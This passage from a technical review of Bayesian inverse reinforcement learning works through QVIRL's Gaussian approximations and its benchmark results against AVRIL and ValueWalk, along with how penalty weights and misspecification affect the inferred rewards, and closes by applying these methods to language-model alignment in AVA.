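E[M²] = (μ_a² + σ_a²) Φ(ν) + (μ_b² + σ_b²) Φ(−ν) + (μ_a + μ_b) ω φ(ν),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Φ(ν) is the probability that a is the better action. For two actions, both formulas are exact. The approximation consists of treating M as a Gaussian with this mean and variance.

Suppose that μ_a = 1, μ_b = 0 and both standard deviations are 1. If the two values are independent, ω = 1.414 and ν = 0.707, so Φ(ν) = 0.760 and φ(ν) = 0.311. This gives

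E[M] = 0.760 + 0 + 1.414 × 0.311 = 1.20,

E[M²] = 2 × 0.760 + 0.240 + 1.414 × 0.311 = 2.20.

The variance is 2.20 − 1.20² = 0.76, and the standard deviation is 0.87. The expected maximum exceeds both means because b sometimes turns out to be better.

For more actions, the method combines the first two, treats their maximum as a Gaussian, combines that with the third, and so on. It also has to track covariances. For any other quantity Z in the joint Gaussian,

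Cov(M, Z) = Φ(ν) Cov(Q_a, Z) + Φ(−ν) Cov(Q_b, Z),

which weights each action by its probability of being the better one.

Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, found that the Gaussian fit is good when one variable clearly dominates or when all of them have similar distributions. The fit is poor when some variables are much more uncertain than others in ways that give the maximum several peaks or a long tail. The order in which the variables enter can also affect the result, but Hennig found that choosing the best order almost never improved the fit noticeably. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), which applies the method to terrain maps, likewise reports that reordering produces median changes below 0.1% in the mean and 0.35% in the standard deviation.

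A simpler alternative, max-mean, uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean as the state value. In the calculation above, it would give a mean of 1 instead of 1.20, making the implied reward of an action leading to this state 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 too high. If the two means were equal, the state value would be 0.56 too low. With the original means but a correlation of 0.9 between the values, the correct mean would be 1.002 and the error negligible. Max-mean is therefore inaccurate when it is unclear which next action is best, but uncertainty about the overall level of the values does not itself cause this error. In a 3 × 3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found visible errors in only two states. They recommend starting with max-mean when reimplementing QVIRL, although their main results use Clark's method.

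### Scoring actions under an uncertain Q-function

The probability of a demonstrated action is now the average of the Boltzmann formula over the joint Gaussian. This average has no known closed form. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) explain in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that the exponential of a Gaussian has a simple average, but the softmax also divides by a sum of exponentials. They replace the softmax with functions that are easier to average. Doing the same in IRL would change the model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

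QVIRL keeps the softmax and uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*. Lu and colleagues write the softmax in terms of pairwise comparisons between the chosen action and each alternative, then average each comparison separately. The result is

p(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + (3/π²)β²ω_ab²)),

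where the sum runs over all actions b, including a itself, and ω_ab is the standard deviation of Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). Uncertainty about a difference shrinks it towards zero and makes the prediction less confident. With β = 1 and a mean gap of 2.197, the formula gives R a probability of 0.90 if the gap is certain and 0.81 if its standard deviation is 2. The exact average in the second case is 0.80. With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not add up to 1. Lu and colleagues rescale them, but the published QVIRL formula does not include this step.

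Bajgar and colleagues describe their objective as similar to the ELBO. One important difference is that the ELBO averages the logarithm of each action's probability over the possible Q-functions, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability. With two actions, the formula above depends only on the ratio of the mean gap to the square root. A gap of exactly 2.197 and a gap with mean 3.27 and standard deviation 2 both give R a probability of 0.90, so no amount of data on this choice can distinguish them.

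The choice between them depends on the KL term. For state 2 alone, with independent standard normal priors on its two rewards and unlimited demonstrations, the best QVIRL solution has a mean gap of 2.45 and a standard deviation of 0.90, whereas the exact posterior concentrates entirely at 2.197. QVIRL can therefore be too uncertain about what behaviour does reveal, the opposite of AVRIL's failing. This should matter most with many demonstrations of the same choices, but the tests against exact posteriors used few.

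### The prior and auxiliary transitions

The Clark approximation makes each reward a linear combination of Gaussian variables, so the rewards have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the prior is also Gaussian, the KL divergence between the two distributions has an exact formula. In a small problem with known transitions, QVIRL evaluates it over all states and actions, including those no demonstrator visited, so the KL term has the weight that follows from Bayes' rule.

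In continuous problems, QVIRL evaluates the KL on batches of demonstrated and auxiliary transitions. The auxiliary transitions can come from trial runs of the current policy, an existing log or random exploration, because the Bellman equation applies to any action. Unlike AVRIL's KL, QVIRL's compares all the rewards in a batch jointly, so it accounts for their correlations. But using batches loses the natural balance between the KL and the likelihood, so the user has to choose a weight for the KL term.

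The KL divergence includes the squared distance between the mean reward and the prior mean. When transitions are random, estimating this squared distance from one recorded next state brings back the double-sampling bias. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a large dataset contains many transitions from similar states. These transitions reduce the noise in the training signal but do not remove the bias from squaring. The gridworld tests avoid this bias by using the exact expectation.

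### Accuracy on 100 random gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids and gave each method five demonstrations of at most five steps. For each grid, they drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples to serve as the reference posterior. They also modified AVRIL to use the known transitions and cover all states and actions. They tuned AVRIL's λ on ten further grids, choosing the value that brought it closest to the reference, an advantage that QVIRL did not have.

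| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance to the reference | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Mean log-density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Difference from the reference's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

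The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, QVIRL is much closer to the exact posterior. AVRIL's nominal 90% intervals contain the true reward only about half the time, which confirms that its distributions are too narrow even with known dynamics and a tuned λ.

QVIRL's coverage of 0.901 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prior was the distribution that generated the rewards. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also cover about 90% of the rewards. With a standard deviation of 3, the prior's expected log-density is −2.52, close to the scores of both ValueWalk and QVIRL. The demonstrations contain at most 25 steps on a 64-state grid, so many rewards remain almost as uncertain as they were under the prior.

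The distance to the reference and the returns from planning with each recovered reward distribution are more informative. The table gives returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. For each method, one policy maximises the average return over that method's posterior, and a second, risk-averse policy maximises the average over the worst 10% of cases. The last column shows the policies' returns in the worst 10% of cases under the ValueWalk posterior.

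| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average return | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average return | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average return | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL comes fairly close to ValueWalk's results, which a method that returned only the prior could not do. AVRIL's reward leads to worse behaviour than acting at random, although its predictions of the demonstrator's actions are only slightly further from the reference than QVIRL's. This fits AVRIL's design, in which the reward network learns about behaviour only indirectly.

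QVIRL's risk-averse policy improves the worst cases by only 0.7, well within the error margins, and lowers the average return under the reference posterior from 106.4 to 89.6. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than the mean.

### LunarLander, Highway and Atari

Larger environments have no exact posterior to compare with, so Bajgar and colleagues evaluated policies and predictions on LunarLander and Highway, a simulated drive through traffic on a multi-lane road. QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer trajectories than behavioural cloning, AVRIL and IQ-Learn, and its results varied less between runs. With a single trajectory, it predicted unseen actions well, while the other methods overfitted. The advantage shrank with more data, and all the methods reached the demonstrator's level by 15 trajectories on LunarLander and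 3 on Highway. Outside the Atari games, QVIRL trained in 2–15 minutes on one processor core.

The Atari games Pong and Space Invaders test whether the method can learn from raw images. Each method received 20 demonstrations per game:

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
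| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

IQ-Learn has the highest score in both games, although its lead over QVIRL is within the error margins. QVIRL assigns much higher probabilities to the demonstrator's unseen actions than the other methods do. But both games normally offer six actions, and guessing uniformly among them would give a log-likelihood of −1.79, so QVIRL's predictions are less overconfident than the others but not informative on average. The likelihood comparison also favours QVIRL somewhat, because QVIRL averages over uncertain Q-values while each of the other methods uses a single set of outputs.

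For these games, Bajgar and colleagues built QVIRL's reward prior by hand from several measures of image similarity, with weights chosen for each game. On LunarLander and Highway, training adjusts the prior's scale and smoothness along with the network, so the prior there depends partly on the data.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A distribution over Q-values can also help decide which demonstration to request next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) defines Reward-EIG, which selects the starting state from which a demonstration is expected to give the most information about the reward. ActiveVaR, an earlier rule by Brown and colleagues, selects the starting state where the current policy's shortfall from optimal is largest at a chosen percentile of the posterior.

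The rules serve different purposes. Once one action is clearly worse than another, measuring exactly how much worse cannot improve the policy, but Reward-EIG may still select queries for that information. ActiveVaR focuses on poor decisions, but it can query the wrong state, because a shortfall measured at the starting state may come from a choice much later on the path.

On the random grids, Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, so the researchers had to sample rewards from it and solve a planning problem for each sample. On LunarLander, they started QVIRL with one trajectory and requested ten-step segments. Both rules for choosing starting states performed substantially better than random choice. This is good evidence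 that QVIRL's uncertainty helps identify useful states, but random choice was the only comparison.

### What QVIRL assumes

The Gaussian family limits which posteriors QVIRL can represent. On a 3 × 3 grid, its distributions over state values matched the ValueWalk samples well, but its reward distributions fitted less closely because many of the exact reward distributions were skewed. The means and variances were still roughly right. In continuous problems, the kernel also prevents QVIRL from representing negative correlations between Q-values.

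QVIRL also assumes that the rationality coefficient β is known. In the main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave it the β that had generated the demonstrations, so the good calibration on the grids depends on knowing exactly how often the demonstrator errs. With human demonstrators, β is uncertain, and QVIRL's intervals do not include that uncertainty.

Finally, training constrains the distribution only where the data contain transitions. QVIRL can run on demonstrations alone, but Bajgar and colleagues recommend auxiliary data because uncertainty matters most in states the demonstrator did not visit. A simulator can easily supply such data. In hospital records like those used for AVRIL, every transition follows a doctor's decision, so QVIRL's estimates for treatments no doctor tried would depend on how the network extrapolates.

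## How the weights change the solution

Most of the objectives so far add up terms that measure different things, such as a log-likelihood, a divergence between beliefs and a Bellman error, so someone has to choose how to weight them. In AVRIL, that choice largely determines the apparent certainty about the reward. QVIRL avoids AVRIL's weight but depends on other weights.

### Multipliers and fixed penalties

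AVRIL's original constraint keeps the average of −ln q(δ), the negative log-density of the TD values under the reward distribution, below a tolerance ε. The textbook method subtracts λ × (average of −ln q(δ) − ε) from the rest of the objective, also averaged over the data, and searches for the Lagrange multiplier λ at which the limit is just met. The user chooses ε, and solving the problem determines λ. A small increase in ε raises the best achievable objective by about λ times the increase. If the solution would satisfy the limit without the constraint, λ is zero.

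Chan and van der Schaar ultimately use a fixed penalty, where the user chooses λ and accepts whatever mismatch results.

The two approaches can give the same answer in a convex problem if the user picks the right multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position* that without convexity there may be no right multiplier. Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But the penalised objective, cos x + c sin x, is concave, so its minimum lies at an end of the range. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, where cos x is largest.

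Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. They then adjusted the weight automatically during training. With 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, the classifier hit the target, with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have contained a suitable penalty weight.

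The self-adjusting method is dual ascent. For AVRIL it would work like this:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Take a gradient step on both networks with the current λ.
3. Compute the average of −ln q(δ) on a batch and subtract ε.
4. Add a small multiple of the difference to λ, and reset λ to zero if it has become negative.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The extra computation is small. Ramirez and colleagues measured increases in training time of 5.2% and 1.6% in two experiments. However, λ can oscillate, especially when small batches make the measured mismatch noisy. In the cosine example, plain dual ascent never converges.

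An augmented Lagrangian usually stops the oscillation by also penalising the square of the violation. The effective weight on the constraint becomes λ + c × violation, for some positive c, so it changes as soon as the violation does. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent update with enough damping and recovered arcsin ε at every level they tested.

AVRIL loses this feedback because it fixes λ. The objective keeps favouring a narrower reward distribution after the mismatch has become small, and the same λ can leave different mismatches in different datasets. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for soft preferences and regularisers, but Bellman consistency is hard to regard as a preference, since a Q-function that violates it belongs to a different reward. They recommend building the constraint into the parameterisation where the problem's structure allows. IQ-Learn and QVIRL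 do this by computing the reward from Q.

### How λ sets AVRIL's uncertainty

To isolate the effect of λ, hold the Q-function fixed and suppose that a single TD value δ bears on a reward with a standard normal prior. The encoder then maximises

−½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) − (λ/2) ln(2πσ²) − λ(δ − μ)²/(2σ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives

μ = λδ/(σ² + λ).

Doing the same for σ², and substituting this μ, gives

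σ² = (1 − λ) + λδ²σ²/(σ² + λ)².

For δ = 1, the solutions are:

| λ | μ | σ² | −ln q(δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

Depending on λ, the same observation can support almost any degree of confidence. The threshold at λ = 1 comes from the logarithms of σ². The KL term contributes +½ ln σ² to the objective, which favours a wide distribution, and the λ term contributes −(λ/2) ln σ², which favours a narrow one. At λ = 1 they cancel. Above 1, the objective rises without limit as the encoder sets μ = δ and shrinks σ, and only early stopping or a floor on the variance would keep σ above zero.

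The last column links λ to the original constraint. Each tolerance below 1.42 corresponds to a multiplier between 0 and 1, so a fixed λ above 1 matches no tolerance. Restoring the constraint would prevent a runaway collapse, but σ would still be unreliable. With the same data, setting ε = 1.01 would give a variance of 0.74, and setting ε = 0.39 would give 0.28.

When the TD value is large relative to the prior, with |δ| > 1 + λ, the reward distribution is wider than the prior. For example, δ = 2 and λ = 0.5 give μ = 0.55 and σ² = 1.30. Widening the distribution makes a surprising value more probable while adding little to the KL penalty. At λ = 1, the variance is |δ| − 1 instead of zero when |δ| is above 1, so δ = 2 gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

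The same case shows that AVRIL can have constrained solutions that no fixed weight recovers. Let δ = 2 and require −ln q(δ) to be at most 0.49. The distribution closest to the prior that meets this limit has μ = 1.66 and σ² = 0.27, and its multiplier is 1.3. With λ fixed at 1.3, however, this point is not a local maximum of the objective. Gradient ascent from a slightly wider distribution moves to σ² = 0.51, where −ln q(δ) is 0.89, above the limit. From a slightly narrower one, it shrinks the variance to zero. An augmented Lagrangian with a large enough c would keep gradient ascent at this solution, because its effective weight drops as soon as the distribution becomes too narrow.

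### Several TD values for one reward

If n TD values apply to the same reward and the KL is counted once, as in the ELBO, their λ terms add up. The formulas then use nλ in place of λ, and the threshold becomes nλ = 1. For example, with 100 identical TD values of size 1 or less, any λ of 0.01 or more gives zero variance. AVRIL's published objective repeats the KL for every recorded tuple, so its threshold stays at λ = 1. Counting the KL once per reward would require a different λ for every dataset.

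If the TD values differ, with average m and variance s², the condition for the variance becomes

σ² = (1 − nλ) + nλ[(m − μ)² + s²]/σ².

The scatter s² keeps σ² above zero. As n grows, μ approaches m and σ² approaches s², so σ ends up measuring how much the TD values vary from visit to visit.

In the two-state example, the TD value for going right in state 1 is −0.59 nine times in ten and 1.39 otherwise. With λ = 1 and the KL counted once, 100 visits give μ = −0.39 and σ = 0.60. The average of 100 values has a standard error of only 0.06, so σ greatly overstates the sampling uncertainty. Even after a million visits, σ would still be 0.59. It also leaves out the uncertainty about the overall level of the rewards in each state.

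### The collapse in a gridworld

Bajgar and colleagues saw the effect of λ in the 3 × 3 grid with the wide prior (a standard deviation of 66 for each state's reward). They also tried values above and below 0.2, the λ that produced the collapse described earlier.

| λ | AVRIL's reward distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Essentially the prior |
| 0.2 | Standard deviation below 0.2 in five of the nine states |
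| 0.5 | Standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of the nine states |

The threshold formula accounts for most of this pattern. The rewards depend only on the state, while the λ term covers all five actions, so each reward has five TD values. If the code counts the KL once per state, the threshold is λ = 1/5 = 0.2.

The published description mentions only a KL evaluated across all states and actions, so it leaves open whether the KL is counted once per state or once per action. The results favour once per state. Had the code repeated the KL for each action, the threshold would have been 1, and λ = 0.5 would have left every state with a standard deviation of at least 66 × √0.5 = 47. The formula matches the results less closely at λ = 0.1, where it allows a standard deviation as low as 47, noticeably narrower than the prior.

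It also makes sense that only some states collapsed at 0.2. Exactly at the threshold, σ² equals the prior's standard deviation times the root-mean-square gap between the TD values and μ. A gap of 10 gives σ = 26, while σ falls below 0.2 only if the gap is under 0.0006. The outcome depends on how small training has made this gap in each state. AVRIL also trains the Q-function, so it can remove the scatter in the TD values by finding Q-values for which all five actions imply the same reward. Past the threshold, doing so raises the objective without limit.

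So a fivefold difference in λ separates a distribution that reflects almost no learning from one that expresses near-certainty. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing a value in between.

### The weight that QVIRL keeps

QVIRL needs no consistency weight, but in continuous problems the user has to weight the KL term. The loss for each batch is

κ × KL(rewards in the batch)/(number of transitions in the batch) − Σ ln p(a|s),

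where the sum covers the demonstrated actions in the batch. Bajgar and colleagues also write λ for the coefficient κ, but it does a different job from AVRIL's λ. It sets the strength of the prior and cannot separate the Q-values from their rewards.

A simplified case shows what κ has to be to match Bayes' rule. Suppose that a problem has M independent rewards, that the log contains N demonstrated steps, and that each batch draws b of them. On average, a batch contains a fraction b/N of the log-likelihood, so it should contain the same fraction of the full KL. The full KL is M times the average KL per reward, which gives

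κ = bM/N.

With 64 rewards and a batch of 64, κ should be 4.1 for 1,000 steps and 0.41 for 10,000. A user who kept κ at 4.1 for 10,000 steps would give the prior ten times its proper weight, and further demonstrations would never reduce the prior's influence.

A continuous space has no equivalent of M. Nearby rewards are correlated, so the KL does not grow in proportion to the number of points, and κ has to be chosen by judgement. Bajgar and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to evaluate the KL at a set of representative points called trainable inducing points. This could preserve the balance from Bayes' rule, but it is difficult to cover a high-dimensional space densely enough. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as robust to the relative weighting of the KL and the likelihood.

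### A Bellman weight when the reward is known

The squared Bellman penalty has also found a use in educational testing. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, want to measure how well people solve interactive tasks, and in their setting the task's designer supplies the reward. Each person j has a separate rationality coefficient βⱼ, which serves as the measure of ability, and everyone shares one Q-function. Training minimises

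−Σ ln π(a|s, βⱼ) + λ × average of (Q(s,a) − r − γV(s′))²,

plus a term that keeps each ln βⱼ near the population average.

The weight λ helps define the ability that the test measures. At λ = 0, the Q-function summarises what the group tends to do, so βⱼ measures agreement with the group. If most players make the same mistake, a player who repeats it gets a higher score. As λ grows, Q approaches the soft Q-function for the task's known reward, and βⱼ increasingly measures good play.

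The likelihood in this objective is a sum over recorded actions, but the Bellman term is an average. Doubling the amount of data therefore halves the influence of the Bellman term unless the analyst also doubles λ.

Xu and Ji fixed λ in advance and reported neither its value nor the effect of changing it. They simulated 200 players on peg-solitaire boards and compared their results with published figures for an earlier model by Michelle LaMar, which solves a planning problem for each candidate ability. On a board with 5,923 states, their method had a root-mean-square error in ln βⱼ of 0.099 and took 19 seconds, compared with 0.403 and 371 seconds for the earlier model. Their method also ran on a board with 23 million states, where the earlier model is impractical, but with an error of 0.452. Moves in peg solitaire are deterministic, so the double-sampling bias does not arise.

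These results show that one shared Q-function can support accurate estimates of ability, but it is unclear how much the Bellman penalty contributes because there is no comparison with λ = 0.

Xu and Ji also analysed 1,133 episodes of a science game and found a correlation of 0.58 between the estimated coefficient and total reward. However, the game's rewards help to train the Q-function through the Bellman term, and Xu and Ji kept mainly the steps at which the cumulative reward changed by at least 1. Those choices alone would produce some correlation, so the result is weaker support than it appears.

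### The rationality coefficient as a weight

Unless β is known, choices determine the gaps between Q-values only up to scale. Xu and Ji remove this ambiguity by dividing the differences between actions by their typical size in the data. In IRL, the reward has the same ambiguity, so behaviour determines only the product βr.

Let u = βr be the reward measured in units of the demonstrator's noise. The likelihood depends only on u, so it cannot distinguish between pairs of β and r with the same product. A prior or a penalty on r does distinguish between them, and β then acts as a weight. For example, a penalty of r²/2 equals u²/(2β²), so doubling the assumed β has the same effect on the fitted behaviour as dividing the penalty by four or multiplying IQ-Learn's α by four. Similarly, QVIRL makes the same predictions with β = 2 and a reward prior of mean −1 and standard deviation 3 as with β = 1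 and a prior of mean −2 and standard deviation 6.

This helps explain an experiment in which Bajgar and colleagues deliberately gave QVIRL the wrong β. They chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL on every combination of learner's β and demonstrator's β. They repeated this for 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

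With little data, QVIRL did best when β was set below its true value, which treats the demonstrator as less rational than it really was. A lower β narrows the prior on u, and this extra regularisation helps when data are scarce. The effect of a wrong β depended on the amount of data, but slightly underestimating it was generally safer than overestimating it. The experiment scored predicted actions and did not measure errors in the reward.

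A wrong β doesn't change the ranking of plans if it only rescales the reward, but it matters when the reward is compared with something in known units. In state 2 of the example, the gap between R and L is 2.197 under β = 1 and 1.099 under β = 2, and both models fit the original choices equally well. If the demonstrator is then offered a payment worth 1.5 for choosing L, the predicted probability of R falls from 0.90 to 0.67 under β = 1 and to 0.31 under β = 2.

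Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β along with the Q-values. With a single demonstrator, the estimate of β would depend on the reward scale assumed in the prior, because the choices determine only the product of β and the Q-values. Data from several demonstrators with the same reward would at least identify the ratios of the demonstrators' coefficients, as in Xu and Ji's model.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

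The Boltzmann formula itself may misdescribe the demonstrator. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which mistakes about the demonstrator leave the inferred reward usable. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and returns a reward for which its model reproduces the observed policy. Their strict test is whether this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, while a more lenient test requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

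A Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values can still pass the strict test if β is wrong, but any other mistake makes it fail. It passes the lenient test for any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest, such as a person who takes the best action 60% of the time and otherwise picks among the rest at random. A model with soft Q-values can likewise pass the strict test with the wrong temperature, but not with any other mistake. A model that assumes perfect choices fails both tests if it is wrong in any way.

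Because of potential shaping, none of these models guarantees even the right optimal policies when the assumed discount factor or transitions are wrong, except in trivial cases. In the example, suppose we start from the rewards with L at zero, subtract 100 from both rewards in state 2, and add 90 to r(1,R). With γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. If the right discount factor is 0.92, they no longer cancel. The advantage of R over L in state 1 changes from 1.43 to −0.57, so the agent prefers to end the episode.

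Skalse and Abate expected small mistakes in γ to do little damage in practice, but left the question for later work. They return to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a measure of distance between rewards. To compute it, they replace each reward with its smallest equivalent under shaping, scale both results to length one, and halve the distance between them. The measure is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and is at most 1. Using this measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

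The analysis covers every reward that fits the observed policy, including extreme ones like the shift by 100. A method that favours small rewards would not choose the shifted reward, so a penalty or prior gives some protection against a slightly wrong γ. This protection weakens as the weight on the penalty falls, and it does not prevent errors that are just as possible with small rewards.

People also depart from the standard models in systematic ways. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people are sensitive to risk and that they discount the future hyperbolically, which can make them reverse their plans as a reward comes closer. Learning the demonstrator's decision process from the same data does not solve this in general, because an agent that minimises −r behaves exactly like one that maximises r.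 Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such degenerate answers.

### Choosing weights without a true reward

When there is no true reward to compare against, the natural way to choose a weight is to pick the value that gives the best predictions of held-out actions. This is a good test of the policy, and it can reveal a penalty so strong that the model underestimates the demonstrator's preferences, or so weak that the model overfits a few trajectories.

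However, held-out likelihood cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping. In the earlier two-state example, the rewards recovered by five different rules all get exactly the same score on any amount of new data from the original environment. The score also cannot separate β from the scale of the reward.

Held-out likelihood also can't test AVRIL's σ, because σ plays no part in predicting actions. Choosing λ by held-out likelihood selects the value that best regularises the Q-function, and σ is a by-product of that choice. The score can also be a poor guide to performance. On Pong, AVRIL had a better held-out log-likelihood than IQ-Learn but played far worse.

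Simulation can test some of what the likelihood does not measure. An analyst can draw rewards from the prior, generate as many demonstrations as the real dataset contains, and check how often the method's 90% intervals include the drawn rewards. The intervals should also be narrower than the prior's wherever the demonstrations are informative. Simulation requires a model of the environment, and it tests the weights only for demonstrators who behave as simulated. It may also show that no weight is good enough, as in the random gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues, where AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow even with a tuned λ.

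For methods with a separate reward and Q-function, the analyst can also set a tolerance in units of reward, such as a root-mean-square Bellman error of 1% of a typical reward, and use dual ascent to find the weight. This makes it easy to check whether the reward and Q-function are consistent, but it does not determine which shaped reward to choose.

Repeating the analysis with different weights and priors shows which conclusions depend on them. But agreement between the results is weak evidence that a conclusion is right. In the example, four of the five rules lead to R after the way to state 2 closes, and only the reward with L at zero leads to L. If the demonstrator then chooses R in 7 of the first 20 episodes, the log-likelihood of that reward is 2.1 higher than that of its nearest rival, a likelihood ratio of about 8, and 9.5 higher than that of the log-policy, a ratio of more than 10,000.

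## Applications to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities form a Boltzmann policy with logits in place of Q-values and β = 1, so methods that recover rewards from Q-functions apply to text with little change. The demonstrations are human-written text or the output of a larger model.

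### Text generation as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Because transitions are known and deterministic, there is no need to estimate their probabilities, and squared Bellman errors computed with soft values have no double-sampling bias. Responses also have a maximum length, so setting γ = 1 is safe.

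Potential shaping does less damage here too. With β = γ = 1, the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Over a complete response y to a prompt x, the values of successive states cancel. If the value after the end marker is zero, what remains is

total reward = ln π(y|x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every response to prompt x, so shaping cannot change how the reward ranks complete responses to the same prompt. It can still change how much credit each token gets, how unfinished responses score, and how responses to different prompts compare.

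A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and almost every long stretch of text occurs only once in the data, so the demonstrator's probabilities must come from a model that generalises well. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state no longer helps, because each new state already contains the last action. The formula for the total reward also assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, so if writers repeat a popular misconception more often than they correct it, the misconception gets the higher reward.

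### AVA: AVRIL's objective on a transformer

AVA (Approximated Variational Alignment), introduced in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, trains a language model with AVRIL's three terms. It adds two output layers (heads) to a transformer. The Q head gives a Q-value for each token in the vocabulary, and the reward head gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward for the token just written. The prior on each reward is a standard normal.

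One version, AVA-d, learns from demonstrations alone, while the other, AVA-p, learns from preference data, in which people have marked one of two responses as better. AVA-p raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A contrast term also pushes the reward at the end of the response higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

Cai and colleagues first tested whether the reward head scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would be right half the time. They used three preference datasets and two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and BART. The Bradley–Terry baseline is the standard reward model, in which the probability of a preference depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The Preference Transformer variant weights rewards by the network's attention, and AVA reuses this weighting. Table rows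 that begin with "Without" show results for AVA-p with part of it removed.

| Accuracy (%) | Harmless, GPT-2 | Harmless, BART | Helpful, GPT-2 | Helpful, BART | Summary, GPT-2 | Summary, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.02 | 68.96 | 69.39 | 67.56 | 59.27 | 59.27 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.26 | 71.32 | 71.37 | 72.37 | 59.31 | 56.91 |
| AVA-p, complete | 70.27 | 72.30 | 72.37 | 74.84 | 61.79 | 64.31 |
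| Without the IRL terms | 69.48 | 67.46 | 68.87 | 65.38 | 58.96 | 58.46 |
| Without attention weights | 70.06 | 70.73 | 69.81 | 69.32 | 60.55 | 58.89 |
| Without the contrast term | 70.06 | 70.73 | 69.81 | 69.32 | 60.55 | 58.58 |
| Without lowering rejected likelihoods | 70.54 | 70.36 | 69.75 | 69.15 | 62.06 | 58.65 |
| AVA-d | 70.54 | 70.36 | 69.75 | 69.15 | 62.06 | 59.00 |

AVA-p beats both baselines in every column, though by only 0.01 points in the first. The ablation results are less trustworthy. The rows without attention weights and without the contrast term match to two decimal places in five of six columns, although the two changes are unrelated. The last two rows also match in five columns, even though only one of those models was trained on rejected responses. Separately trained models would hardly ever match this closely, so a copying error or a reused run probably explains the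 matches. The same matches appear in the 2024 preprint.

At least one row of each pair is therefore probably wrong, and the table can't be used to separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the contrast term. This probable error also undermines the surprising claim that AVA-d, which learns only from chosen responses, is the best method in two columns, because those scores may belong to the variant that also learns from rejected ones.

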